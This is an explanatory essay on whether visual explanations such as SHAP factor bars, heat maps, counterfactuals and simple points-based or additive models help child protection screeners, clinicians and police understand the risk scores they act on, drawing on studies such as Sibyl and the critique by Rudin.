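# Whether visual tools can help doctors, social workers and police officers understand the algorithms they act on

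## What frontline professionals receive from a model, and what it would mean to understand it

Child protection agencies in the United States received 4.3 million reports of possible abuse or neglect in 2018 and investigated 56% of them. The screeners who choose which reports to investigate work in teams in one Colorado county, and give each report five to ten minutes. They spend most of that time on the details of the case, then discuss it for a minute or two before deciding. *Sibyl* (Zytek, Liu and colleagues, 2021) reports that the county was about to give these teams a risk score from 1 to 20, with 20 the highest risk, which a machine learning model computes from records about the family. The researchers had three teams decide on old reports with the score available. When the score differed from their own view, the teams tended to ignore it. One team said afterwards that it had not known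 "enough of what the score means to know how to accurately use it".

Other professions get a model's output in other forms. Nurses and doctors on a hospital ward get an alert that a patient may soon deteriorate. Family doctors interviewed at a public clinic in Singapore see chest X-rays with colour laid over the places where software has detected something abnormal (Kuang, Fong and colleagues, *Primary Care Doctors' Perspectives and Experiences*, 2026). A Spanish police officer who takes a woman's complaint about a violent partner fills in a form and gets back a risk grade, which since 2025 has been low, medium, high or extreme (Spain's Ministry of Territorial Policy and Democratic Memory, 2025).

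Frontline professionals, such as doctors, social workers and police officers, make decisions about a particular patient, family, suspect or place with the help of a model they did not build. They receive the model output, which may be a score, a probability, a label, an alert or a recommendation.

### From factors to an output

A machine learning model is trained on past cases with recorded outcomes. For the Colorado model, each case is a child whom someone reported, and the outcome is whether the authorities removed that child from home within the next two years. Each case is described by factors, such as the child's age or the number of earlier referrals. (Machine learning researchers call these "features", but Zytek and colleagues adopted the screeners' word, "factors".) The training procedure gives every factor a weight, predicts the outcome of each past case, measures the errors, and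 adjusts the weights to reduce them, repeating this until the weights settle. The model then uses those weights to make a prediction for a new case. If four earlier referrals count for more than two, that comes from the records rather than from a rule someone wrote, so the weights also reflect anything odd about how the records were made.

In the Colorado model the arithmetic is a sum:

prediction = starting value + (weight 1 × factor 1) + … + (weight 461 × factor 461)

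The training method, LASSO regression, minimises the prediction error plus a penalty proportional to the total size of the weights. The penalty pushes many weights to zero, so the prediction uses far fewer than 461 factors. A final step converts the prediction to the scale of 1 to 20.

Hospital models are often of a different kind. The model used in *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* (Brown, Oguss and colleagues, 2026) was trained on 284,302 hospital admissions and estimates a patient's likelihood of dying or moving to intensive care within 24 hours. It has only 55 factors (vital signs, laboratory results, demographic details), but it takes in their values at many points during the stay. It is a deep neural network, which computes many weighted sums, applies a nonlinear function to each, and feeds the results into further layers of sums. The effect of a heart rate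 of 110 on the output may therefore depend on the breathing rate, the oxygen supply, and the heart rate six hours earlier, so no single number in the model is the weight of heart rate. Models that read X-rays are even harder to understand, because their factors are the grey values of pixels, which mean nothing individually. The software in the Singapore clinic was trained on 262,445 chest X-rays, according to *Deep learning for pediatric chest x-ray diagnosis*.

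An engineer could print out every weight in a neural network, but that would not help anyone understand it. *Explaining Decisions Made With AI* (Leslie and Briggs, 2021), a workbook for children's social care from Britain's Alan Turing Institute, explains that these systems link hundreds, thousands or even billions of data points at a time, and people do not think like that.

A black-box model gets from factors to output in a way too complex for a person to follow. An interpretable model is simple enough that a person can follow its whole calculation when it is displayed. The usual remedy for a black box is an after-the-fact explanation ("post-hoc" in the literature), a simplified account of what the finished model did, produced by a second method. The Colorado model doesn't fit neatly into either class. It is a sum, which is about the simplest kind of model, but it has hundreds of terms,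 too many for a screener to follow in five minutes. Zytek and colleagues applied an after-the-fact method to it for their display.

Explanations also differ in scope. A global explanation describes how the model behaves in general, for instance which factors matter most across all cases. A local explanation accounts for one output. Most of what designers put in front of frontline professionals is local, and it comes in a few standard forms:

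- A factor contribution is a number that gives how far one factor pushed one output up or down, usually drawn as a bar. SHAP, a widely used method, works these out by adding factors to the calculation one at a time and noting how the output moves. Since a factor's effect can depend on which others are already in, SHAP averages over the orders in which they could enter.
- A heat map is a colour overlay on an image that marks the parts said to have influenced the output most. A plainer relative is the box that some fracture software draws around a suspected abnormality, which NICE's *Artificial intelligence software to help detect fractures on X-rays in urgent care* (2024) describes. NICE, which assesses medical technologies for the health service in England, treats such software as a decision aid for the staff who read an X-ray before a radiologist does.
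- A counterfactual explanation states what would have to differ in the case for the output to change: with a lower heart rate and less added oxygen, this patient would have fallen below the alarm threshold.

An explanation is separate from the model it describes, so it can be wrong about the model. Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what the model actually computed.

### Five meanings of "understanding the model"

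The Colorado screeners complained that they did not know what the score meant or how "we got to the score". These are separate gaps, and a display that fills one may not fill the other. The word "understanding" covers at least five different kinds of knowledge.

The most basic kind of understanding is knowing **what the output predicts**. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call screeners have worked since 2016 with a similar 1-to-20 score, which represents the likelihood that the child will be placed outside the home within two years. Like the other child protection scores, it does not predict whether the child is in danger tonight. When Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) put this point to five of the workers there, in *Why Do I Care What's Similar?*, all five agreed that the tool was predicting a different "risk" from the one they were judging. One explained that screeners look at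 immediate safety, not whether the child will be removed. A sentence on the screen could supply this knowledge without a picture, but it would not make a two-year forecast any more useful for a decision about this week.

Understanding a model also means knowing **which information went in** and which did not. An Allegheny worker asked for this, "just knowing what data sources it's using". A list would be enough if someone kept it current. In January 2026, when Spain's police system, VioGén, had more than 100,000 active cases, its managers told El País (*El sistema Viogén ampliará sus indicadores de riesgo*, 2026) that they would drop some risk indicators that had lost statistical importance and add others, including attempted strangulation. An officer whose knowledge of the form is a year old may then be wrong about what the grade covers. The data a model learned from matters too. The Singapore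 software learned from 262,445 X-rays, all of adults, which gives a doctor a reason to hesitate before relying on it for a child's X-ray.

**Why this case scored as it did** is what people usually have in mind when they ask for an explanation, and bars, heat maps and counterfactuals are well suited to showing it. But the answer they give may not be faithful to the model, or may not go deep enough. An Allegheny screener, shown a mock-up that listed a mother's fourth referral as one factor, wanted to know what the reports contained, because they might all concern the same incident or come from neighbours reporting each other in retaliation. The model counts referrals, so a bar can represent it accurately and still leave out what the screener needs to judge whether the count means anything.

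A person may also be able to **predict the model's output** for a case before seeing that output. A display can at most help someone acquire this skill. Some Allegheny workers had tried to teach themselves by systematically varying the tool's inputs and watching the score. Researchers test for the skill by forward simulation, in which they give a person a case and an explanation and ask what the model will output. The right answer is whatever the model outputs, even if the model is wrong about the patient.

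The last kind of understanding is knowing **when the model fails**. The Singapore clinic set its software to miss as little as possible. At the chosen threshold, the software flags 93.2% of abnormal X-rays (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 71.7% of normal ones (its specificity). Several doctors had noticed that it "overcalls", and one wanted to know the sensitivity, the specificity and the standard of comparison before trusting it, as with any other medical test. Another had found that the software does not compare an X-ray with earlier ones, so it marks a patch of pneumonia as abnormal even when the patch is shrinking. A heat map shows none of this. A screen can show error rates, or a warning that a case is unusual, but only after somebody has checked the software's outputs against what really happened.

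Models' grades often go unchecked against what happens afterwards. The BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed* describes a woman whom VioGén, the algorithm Spanish police use in domestic violence cases, graded as medium risk in January 2025. That grade meant police would follow up within 30 days, rather than within a week as for high risk, and she was killed within three weeks. A chart of the factors behind her grade could have shown the officer what the form had picked up, but not how often women with that grade are attacked again. Spain's interior ministry has the data to work this out but has rarely let academics use them, and the BBC found that nobody had independently audited the algorithm.

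The Turing workbook makes some of the same distinctions. Its "rationale", "data" and "safety and performance" explanations correspond roughly to why the case scored as it did, what went into the score, and how reliable the system is. It adds explanations of fairness, of wider impact, and of who is responsible and whom to contact for a human review, none of which a drawing of the calculation contains.

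Professionals rank these kinds of knowledge differently from designers of explanations. Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, interviewed 14 intensive-care doctors and nurses in Australia and showed them alerts for which two explanation methods gave different accounts of the factors involved. The differences did not bother them much as long as the alert was correct. They valued explanations mainly for building trust at the start, and expected them to matter less once experience had shown whether the tool was right. That expectation was a forecast, since none of the decision tools they had used before was AI-driven.

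### Three ways to test an explanation

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) complained that the field relied on "you'll know it when you see it" to judge whether an explanation had worked, and they sorted the possible tests into three kinds.

The most direct way to evaluate an explanation is to have real professionals use it on real tasks. For example, doctors diagnose a disease with the help of the explanation, and researchers measure whether they catch more errors or discriminate less. Doshi-Velez and Kim also compare this benefit with how much an explanation from a human colleague would have helped, which is a demanding baseline. Such studies are slow and expensive, and professionals have little time to spare, so researchers often shorten the task or use invented cases.

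A cheaper kind of evaluation gives lay people a simplified task that keeps the core of the real one. They might predict the model's output from an input and an explanation (forward simulation), choose the better of two explanations, or say what would have to change in a case to alter the output. These experiments can test a general question, such as which format people understand under time pressure, but they cannot show what a screener will do with the same format when a child's safety is at stake.

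The third kind of evaluation involves no people. Researchers choose a formal property of an explanation, such as how few factors it uses, and compute it. Doshi-Velez and Kim accept this mainly where experiments with people have already shown that the property helps. Without such experiments, a high score for brevity doesn't show that an explanation helps people.

The choice of test matters because researchers often don't test explanations with people at all. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in a large database and confirmed a human evaluation in 128 of them, or 0.7%. The true share is probably a good deal higher, because they read only the papers whose title or abstract contained certain phrases, and those did not include the common phrase "user study". An earlier survey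 they cite, of 300 papers from leading conferences, found that one in five had tested with users. That is still low for a field that is supposed to help people understand models, and some of the evaluations Suh and colleagues found only asked people whether they thought the system was explainable.

The goal is appropriate reliance, which means following the model when it is right and departing from it when it is wrong. Professionals' feeling that they understand a model is easy to measure but may have little to do with how well they decide. Agreement with the model is not a sign of success either. The BBC cites a 2014 study in which Spanish officers accepted VioGén's grade 95% of the time. In interviews for *Decision-making in the Age of the Algorithm*, a guide for public bodies from the British innovation foundation Nesta, more than a third of practitioners were ignoring their tool. Either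 habit could be sensible or disastrous, depending on how often the tool was right and in which cases.

### Four positions

Some would keep the complex model if it is more accurate, and add a picture of the factors behind each output so that the professional can compare them with what she knows about the case. Others argue that decisions this serious require a model simple enough to show in full, and that using a second method to explain a black box is a poor substitute. A third group doubts that the professional needs the model's logic at all, and would give her evidence that it works on cases like hers and a warning about where it does not. Doshi-Velez and Kim themselves allowed that explanation can be unnecessary when a system has been studied well enough in real use. A fourth group argues that the professional owes reasons to the family, patient or suspect she decides about, and that she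 cannot give them if part of her decision rests on a number she cannot explain.

These positions differ on four questions: whether the picture matches what the model did, whether professionals read it correctly, whether their decisions improve, and whether accountability requires them to understand the model regardless. An inaccurate picture would weaken the case for after-the-fact displays but not the case for interpretable models. If professionals misread even an accurate picture, both cases are weaker. If explanations don't improve decisions, only the argument from accountability could still hold.

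## The case for showing which factors drove each output

Suppose a screener in Colorado receives a report about a two-year-old, with a score of 17. She knows from the caller that the mother's violent partner moved out last week, and from the file that the family has four earlier referrals. To combine this information with the score, she needs to know what went into the 17 and roughly how much each part counted. If the four referrals account for most of it, she counts them twice when she adds her own worry about them to the score. If the score comes mainly from the parents' court records, which she hasn't read, it reflects information that is new to her and should influence her more. The partner's departure is almost certainly missing from the county's records, so the score can't reflect it and she has to allow for it herself.

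Supporters of showing the factors behind each output argue that it lets professionals combine the model's information, drawn from records they have no time to read, with things they have heard that are not in any record. This argument doesn't require professionals to understand regression or the model to be right every time.

A list of factors should also help a worker catch mistakes. In Allegheny County, some time after the screening tool went live in 2016, staff discovered that a fault in the database queries had been giving the model zeros in place of real counts, including counts from families' child welfare histories. Some of the scores workers saw were therefore wrong. The tool displayed only the score. If it had also displayed "earlier referrals: 0" for a family with a long record, somebody would probably have noticed. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*,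 consider this possible, but they also think workers might have trusted the list and stopped opening the original records, which were correct and probably helped them override many of the bad scores. The episode doesn't show which would have happened.

A model may also have learned something that makes no sense to a person who knows the work. When Zytek and colleagues showed Colorado screeners a list of factors, one of them saw that two parents' missing dates of birth had lowered the risk score, "which I can't imagine is protective". A missing date shows only that the paperwork is incomplete. The list lets the screener disregard that factor, which a score alone would hide, and still use the rest.

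Showing the factors behind a prediction can sometimes alert professionals to something they missed. In *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025) watched five psychologists at a Danish online clinic use a model that predicts whether an applicant needs treatment for depression, panic disorder, social phobia or a specific phobia. The screen listed the factors for each prediction on the left and the factors against it on the right. One invented applicant was afraid of bridges and heights but had low total scores on all the questionnaires, and the psychologists usually rely on those totals. The model predicted a specific phobia, and the list showed that this came mainly from his answer to one background question, where he had said he had a phobia. "Oh, didn't see that," said one psychologist, and two others reacted similarly.

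This is the clearest example of a factor list doing what its supporters hope for, though the test's set-up made the mistake more likely. At work the psychologists also read what applicants write in their own words, where a person would normally describe the phobia. The test records left this text out, which all five psychologists called a serious limitation of the model.

### What professionals ask for

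Frontline professionals who have been offered reasons along with a score mostly want them. The Colorado screeners told Zytek and colleagues they were confident they would want to know why the model made its predictions, and that the importance of each factor would help. Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues observed and interviewed 13 workers in Allegheny County, where staff had been given the score alone for about five years (*Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, 2022). Many still saw the tool as a missed opportunity to complement their own abilities, and they felt they had received little training or information on how it worked. A score alone also doesn't necessarily prompt people to think about what it means. In a later trial of a similar tool, workers appear to have discussed only the number from 1 to 20 and not the probability of removal it stood for (*Better Together?*,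 2025).

Professionals most want an explanation when they disagree with the model. Wu, Vera and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, interviewed 16 staff at an HIV service in South Carolina, including doctors, nurses, pharmacists and social workers, about a mock-up that displayed each patient's risk of "viral failure", meaning that treatment no longer keeps the virus down. One said they would click for an explanation if the tool rated a patient as high risk but the patient seemed to be at moderate or low risk, and would have no reason to if the two matched. Kalyan Veeramachaneni, the senior researcher on the Colorado project, similarly told Zewe (2021), in *Making machine learning more useful to high-stakes decision makers*, that the screeners wanted to know why the model's prediction differed from their intuition, or to confirm that intuition.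 They did not particularly want to learn what machine learning does.

Of the 14 Australian intensive-care staff interviewed by Rahman and colleagues, six said the need for an explanation depended on how complex the patient or the decision was. Staff don't need an elaborate reason for a bed allocation, for example, but they might when a pneumonia could be something else. Half thought an explanation could help when there was too much information to take in, or could prompt a safety check. One senior doctor said a plausible explanation would force a rethink. Two thought junior staff would need explanations more than senior staff, who already know what to look for.

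Professionals also care which factors they see. Ten of the 14 in Australia wanted trends in measures such as breathing and blood pressure, and had little use for routine items such as length of stay, because ward staff already know that long stays bring complications. The HIV staff looked first for viral load and CD4 immune cell count, the two figures they already use, and then asked about housing, insurance and family support. Seeing the factors let them raise objections they couldn't have raised to a bare score. One said that laboratory data alone would probably not be enough to beat "my non-AI model". Another, looking at an entry for injection drug use, asked when somebody had last updated it.

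Some of what people hope to do with the list is more doubtful. One HIV clinician said that if half of a patient's risk came from having no transport, they would fix transport first. Another imagined a breakdown with 15 points for homelessness, and would then ask a social worker to find the patient housing. That may well be good care, but the bar can't establish it, because the model has learned only that patients with unstable housing more often lose control of the virus, not what happens when somebody houses them. The 15 points could also partly reflect other things that go along with homelessness. One of the Danish psychologists made a related complaint, that the display "doesn't tell the story why the item is important".

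Some clinicians had doubts. The one who imagined the breakdown also said that a risk assessment was unnecessary when the viral load was available, and wanted something to intervene on. Another had no interest in which factor got a higher weight. The groups were also all small and made up of health and social care staff, with no police officers, and the clinicians were mostly discussing prototypes they had tried for about an hour. Their requests are good evidence of what they find missing from a bare score, but don't show that providing it would improve their decisions.

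### How a factor contribution is calculated

SHAP, the method used in the Colorado display and many medical ones, starts from the question of how much each factor contributes when two together raise a risk.

Take an invented model with two factors, whether the family has three or more earlier referrals and whether the child is under one. It gives four possible risks:

| Three or more earlier referrals | Child under one | Risk |
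|---|---|---|
| No | No | 10% |
| Yes | No | 30% |
| No | Yes | 10% |
| Yes | Yes | 50% |

A report comes in about a baby in a family with four earlier referrals. The model's output is 50%, which is 40 points above the risk with neither factor, and SHAP has to divide those 40 points between the child's age and the earlier referrals.

One way is to add the factors one at a time. Adding the referrals first raises the risk from 10% to 30%, so the referrals get 20 points. Adding the child's age then raises it to 50%, so age gets the other 20. But age could just as well go first. The risk would then stay at 10%, so age would get nothing, and adding the referrals would raise it to 50%, so the referrals would get all 40 points.

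| Order | Points for referrals | Points for age | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referrals first | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Age first | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Average | 30 | 10 | 40 |

Neither order is more correct than the other, so SHAP takes the average, 30 points for the referrals and 10 for the child's age. The idea comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it as a fair way to divide a payoff among players who had earned it together. In general:

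contribution of a factor = average, over all orders, of (output just after adding the factor − output just before)

The contributions always add up to the whole difference between the starting point and the output. That makes a bar chart possible. The designer draws a bar for each factor, as long as its contribution, and sorts the bars by length:

| Factor | Contribution to this child's risk |
|---|---|
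| Four earlier referrals | ██████████████████████████████ +30 |
| Child under one | ██████████ +10 |

A factor that lowers the risk gets a bar in the other direction, usually in another colour. A screener can read this in a few seconds, but the bars leave out some information. In the invented model, a child's being under one adds 20 points if there are also three or more referrals, and otherwise adds nothing. The bar of 10 is the average of those two effects, and the screener can't work out the separate effects from it.

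Three factors can enter in six orders and ten factors in more than 3.6 million, so software has to estimate the average from a sample of orders or use a shortcut that suits the type of model. A trained model also needs a value for every factor, so SHAP replaces a left-out factor with values from other cases and averages the results. The starting point is the average output over those cases, and each bar shows how much one factor contributed to the difference between this case's output and that average.

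For a model that is a plain sum, like the one in Colorado, the order makes no difference, and in the standard version of SHAP the contribution comes down to one line:

contribution = weight × (this child's value − average value)

Suppose each earlier referral adds 2 points to the risk score and the average child in the data has five referrals. A child with three referrals gets 2 × (3 − 5) = −4, so the display shows three earlier referrals as lowering the risk. Zewe reports that the Colorado researchers worried about this. The arithmetic is right, because three is below the average for these children, but a screener who sees three reports of abuse shown as lowering the risk may decide that the model is broken.

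The HIV mock-up used LIME, one of several rival methods that can divide the same output differently.

### Heat maps, counterfactuals and rules

Showing each factor's contribution suits factors that have names. In an X-ray the factors are pixels, and a chart with a million bars would be unreadable, so the software looks for regions. *Prescribing a dose of transparency* (Haas, Högemann and Thomas, 2026) reports that Grad-CAM is the method most often used on medical images. The later layers of an image network contain coarse grids, each with high values wherever a certain pattern occurs in the image. Grad-CAM weights each grid by how much the output, say "abnormal", would rise if the grid's values rose slightly. It adds up the weighted grids, discards the negative values, stretches the result to the size of the X-ray and colours it, typically red for the highest values. A doctor can then see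 which areas raised the output but not what in those areas raised it, so a red patch over the lower lung might come from fluid, a rib or a cable lying across the chest.

To produce a counterfactual, software changes as few of a case's values as possible, by as little as possible, until the output crosses a threshold. Suppose the agency in the invented example investigates when the risk is 40% or more. The case of the baby with four earlier referrals then has two counterfactuals. The risk would be 10% if there had been fewer than three referrals, and 30% if the child were one or older. Both are true of the model, but a family or a screener couldn't make either change. Designers usually present counterfactuals as a sentence or as a table with a row for each altered version of the case.

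A rule works in the opposite direction and gives conditions that are enough to determine the output. A method called Anchors searches for a short list of conditions that, when held fixed, nearly always keep the model's answer the same even if everything else varies. For the baby, the rule would be that if there are three or more earlier referrals and the child is under one, the risk is above 40%.

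Haas and colleagues showed all but the heat map to 15 German clinicians, including heart specialists and nurses. The test used seven blood values from one real patient and a model that predicts whether heart failure is about to worsen. Twelve ranked the SHAP bars first. They liked the quick overview, and several noted that the longest bar was for the blood value they would have picked themselves, a hormone that rises when the heart is under strain. One said they didn't know what a SHAP value was. Others wanted to see each value's normal range, or how it had changed over time, since a steep rise can matter more than a high reading.

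The counterfactuals came second, in a table of three altered versions of the patient. Six people at first mistook the rows for successive points in time. Some found the table useful for thinking about treatment, which worried their colleagues. In one version the risk fell because the level of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, was higher, and a cardiologist feared that this might prompt somebody to order a transfusion, "which wouldn't be the right step". The search for the smallest change did not check whether the altered values were physically possible, and the same cardiologist pointed out that a sodium level of 155 would be "incompatible with life".

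Most put the rule last. It gave two blood values and a risk between 67% and 100%. Ten of the 15 found it too simple to add much to what they knew, but a few thought it would suit a discharge letter or a doctor from another specialty.

The twelve-out-of-15 ranking is weaker evidence for factor contributions than it looks. The clinicians saw one example of each method, and the methods came in different formats (a coloured chart, a table full of digits and a line of text), so they may simply have preferred the chart. Eight of them also wanted a combination of methods, and one proposed showing the bars by default with the counterfactuals a click away.

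### Sibyl, a display built with child protection screeners

Zytek and colleagues spent about a year working with 19 social workers and supervisors in the Colorado county that was introducing the 1-to-20 risk score. One of the four researchers, Rhema Vaithianathan, had developed the score. The researchers started in December 2019 by watching teams decide on reports without the model. The teams spent much of each discussion listing factors that made abuse more likely, such as a very young child, and factors that made it less likely, such as a mother who had acted to keep an aggressive partner away from her children, and then weighing the two lists. A chart of each factor's contribution to the score has nearly the same form, which may be why it later did so well.

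When the teams tried the score on old reports, the researchers identified four problems. The screeners distrusted the score, were unsure what it meant, and had no settled way of handling a score they disagreed with, though one team went back to the family's history after seeing a surprisingly high score. They also had ethical worries, chiefly that the score "could be dangerous for people just looking at the number".

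The researchers had identified seven possible problems from a review of 55 papers, and they set the other three aside. One of these was that the model might predict the wrong thing for the decision. They ruled it out because the developers had built the model to supply relevant information. This reason is weak, and the Allegheny workers would probably have rejected it, since they said their own, similar tool predicted a different risk from the one they were judging.

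Zytek and colleagues then designed five displays and showed mock-ups to the screeners. Four of the displays went on to a formal test, in which 13 screeners completed 73 case analyses and marked the displays that had helped:

| Display | What it showed | Called helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Factor contributions | A bar for each factor's effect on this child's score | 91.8% |
| Factor distributions | For a chosen score, the usual factor values and the share of children removed from home | 20.5% |
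| What-if view | The new score after changing up to four factors, or reversing any yes-or-no factor | 16.4% |
| Global importance | A ranking of factors across all cases | 0% |
| Similar cases | Timelines of past cases with similar factor values | Not tested |

The similar-cases view never reached the test because the screeners objected to it. Their profession discourages basing a decision about one family on another that looks similar, since this can introduce bias and become a self-fulfilling prophecy. If the authorities removed a child from the earlier family, the comparison makes removal more likely in the present case, and that removal then becomes a precedent for the next. County officials thought the view might still help them investigate odd scores afterwards. Like the Colorado screeners, the Allegheny workers in the design interviews by Kawakami and colleagues were uncomfortable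 with comparisons to past cases.

In the first interviews, the screeners had asked for something like the what-if view because they wanted to know what could change about a child's situation to reduce the risk. The model can't be used to work this out, because the researchers did not train it on causes. Suppose a screener switches "parent has a court record" from yes to no and the score falls by three. She learns how the model scores families without a court record, but not what would make this child safer. When the screeners saw the mock-up, they warned that people might take it as advice or as a picture of cause and effect. They preferred to keep it for supervisors reviewing past decisions.

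The screeners had milder doubts about the two displays of the model's general behaviour. They thought these contained too much information for a live decision and belonged in training. Nobody found the global ranking helpful for analysing a single case, which fits the screeners' task of deciding about one child in a few minutes.

For the test, each screener watched a short video and then worked through reports from real callers, with the names changed. The factor values were simulated for privacy. The bars were on the page that opened first, which must have helped them, but the gap between 92% and 20% is too wide for that to be the whole explanation. Twelve data scientists and social scientists who had done a trial run before the screeners also called the bars helpful in about 91% of cases. But they reported using the model "a lot" or "a great deal" in 46.4% of cases, against 15.6% for the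 screeners, and one of them, baffled by a case description, decided to "completely defer to the model".

The researchers also asked what had made people trust the model more or less. Among the 41 answers from screeners who gave reasons for trusting it, the most common reason, given in ten answers, was that the score agreed with their own intuition. Comments about the list of factors totalled 21, across three categories: being able to see risk and protective factors at all, particular factors on the list, and how many there were. The bars therefore contributed to trust, but trust that comes from agreement doesn't help screeners find errors, because a screener and a model can agree and both be wrong. One of the Danish psychologists made the same point after an hour with the other model, saying "who knows if I'm wrong and this is wrong as well".

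Much of what the designers learned was about wording. The first version listed all of the more than 400 factors, many of which contributed little or nothing to the score. The final version shows ten and keeps the rest behind a button. Engineers call a factor's effect a "positive contribution" when it raises the score, but the phrase sounds like good news to a social worker, so the display uses "risk factors" and "protective factors" instead. It can show the two side by side, as screeners do in discussion. The model contained the child's age both as a number and as a set of age bands, and one of these could have a long bar while another had none. The designers merged them into a single factor, which distorted nothing because SHAP contributions can be added together. They also replaced "child has siblings: false" with "child does not have siblings".

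None of these changes altered the model, which was already a simple sum. Zytek and colleagues concluded that factors with plain meanings matter more to screeners than a simple calculation. They also noticed that screeners cared more about whether an explanation was true of the child than whether it was true of the model. These can conflict, because a bar that looks absurd may accurately show an absurd weight in the model. A designer who removes the bar to keep the display credible also removes the screener's warning about that weight.

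The strongest argument for the bars was that a professional could use them to find a mistake and correct for it. Zytek and colleagues looked for this and did not see it. Screeners who thought the model was wrong about a case tended to discount the score altogether, rather than work out which factor had caused the error and adjust for it. The researchers suggest that screeners had too little time and were treating the score only as an extra flag. Some screeners did report mismatches between the caller's account and the factors on the screen, but the factors were simulated, so the test itself may have caused these mismatches.

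The study also did not measure whether the display led to better decisions. The simulated cases had no real outcomes to compare the decisions with, no group of screeners worked without the display, and the results are participants' own accounts of their trust, their confidence and what had helped. Zytek told Zewe in 2021 that the team planned to improve the displays and then run a quantitative study of their effect on decisions about real cases.

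## The case for using only models simple enough to be shown whole

Software produces the bars in the Colorado display by running a second calculation on a model the screeners never see. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks serious decisions shouldn't depend on an arrangement like this. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she wrote that "explanations must be wrong." An explanation that captured everything a black box computes would itself be a complete model, and the agency could use it instead of the black box. Any explanation that captures less will misdescribe the model somewhere. If an explanation agrees with the model in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and a doctor can't tell which group her patient is in.

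Even an explanation that reproduces all of a model's outputs may be wrong about the reasons for them. COMPAS is a commercial tool that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to its scores, found that race helped to predict them, and said that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that race is correlated with age and criminal history, so ProPublica's model could imitate the scores by using race even if COMPAS never does.

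This argument is strongest against explanations that stand in for the whole model. The SHAP bars for one case add up exactly, but each bar combines separate effects that the reader can't see. Whether seeing those effects would change a screener's decision is a separate question.

Rudin also has practical objections. COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime, which judges are supposed to weigh separately. Many judges may not know about the omission, but they would if they could see the whole model. COMPAS also needs more than 130 entries per defendant, and if clerks get 1% of entries wrong, nearly three in four forms will contain a mistake. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey Rudin co-wrote, adds that black boxes turn computer-aided medical decisions into automated ones because doctors can't follow the reasoning.

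### Points scores

Rudin's alternative is a model with few enough parts to fit on the screen. The plainest kind is a points score, which doctors have long used on paper. Here is an invented one for the risk that a ward patient will deteriorate within a day:

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| 25 or more breaths a minute | 2 |
| Receiving added oxygen | 1 |
| Confused | 1 |
| Aged 75 or over | 1 |

A patient with no points has odds of 1 to 19, meaning that one such patient deteriorates for every 19 who don't, a risk of 5%. Each point doubles the odds. A patient who is breathing fast and receiving oxygen has three points, so the odds double three times, reaching 8 to 19. That is 8 patients out of 27, or about 30%.

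| Points | Odds | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 19 | 5% |
| 1 | 2 to 19 | 10% |
| 2 | 4 to 19 | 17% |
| 3 | 8 to 19 | 30% |
| 4 | 16 to 19 | 46% |
| 5 | 32 to 19 | 63% |

The two tables are the entire model. A nurse can add up the score in her head, see that it leaves out the patient's blood pressure, and work out what it would be if the patient were taken off oxygen.

A score like this can come from data rather than from a committee. RiskSLIM, a method Rudin helped to develop, chooses whole-number points between −10 and 10 to minimise the prediction error plus a fixed penalty for each factor that gets points. The search is hard for a computer, but rounding the weights of an ordinary regression instead tends to give an inaccurate score. One RiskSLIM score uses five yes-or-no factors about age and earlier arrests to predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested within three years.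 Four of the factors add a point each, and being 40 or over subtracts one. The predicted risk runs from 11.9% for a score of −1 to 95.3% for a score of 4.

Another of Rudin's examples is a model with three rules. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. The model's error rates on data from Broward County, Florida, were similar to those of COMPAS. Anyone reading the rules can also see that the model treats young men differently from young women, which a defendant's lawyer could challenge.

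### Additive models

A points score is crude. In the invented one, 24 breaths a minute count for nothing and 25 count for two points. An additive model gives each factor a curve instead:

log-odds of the outcome = starting value + curve 1 (factor 1) + curve 2 (factor 2) + …

Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Adding to the log-odds multiplies the odds, and adding 0.69 doubles them, so a height of 0.69 on a curve has the same effect as one point in the score above.

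The best-known version is the explainable boosting machine, from Microsoft Research. All its curves start flat, so at first every patient gets the same prediction. The software then takes one factor, say breathing rate, and fits a very small decision tree to the current errors. The tree can divide patients only by their breathing rate. If the predictions were too low for patients who breathe fast, the software raises that end of the curve slightly. It then does the same for each of the other factors, and repeats the whole cycle thousands of times. Because each tree uses only one factor, the trees for that factor add up to a single curve. Other additive models learn the curves differently, for instance with a small neural network for each factor, as *FlagGAM* (2026) describes.

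A designer draws each curve with the factor's values along the bottom and its effect on the log-odds up the side. Four readings from an invented curve for breathing rate might be:

| Breaths a minute | Height of the curve | Effect on the odds |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | +0.69 | Doubled |
| 16 | 0 | None |
| 22 | +0.69 | Doubled |
| 28 | +1.39 | Multiplied by four |

The curve is high at both ends because breathing too slowly is dangerous too, which a single weight for breathing rate could not express. To make a prediction, the software finds the height of each curve at the patient's value and adds these heights to a starting value of −2.94, the logarithm of 1/19. For a patient who takes 28 breaths a minute (worth 1.39) and receives oxygen (worth 0.69), the sum is −2.94 + 1.39 + 0.69 = −0.86, which converts to a risk of 30%. A bar chart of these heights would be an exact account of the prediction,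 since the model does nothing else.

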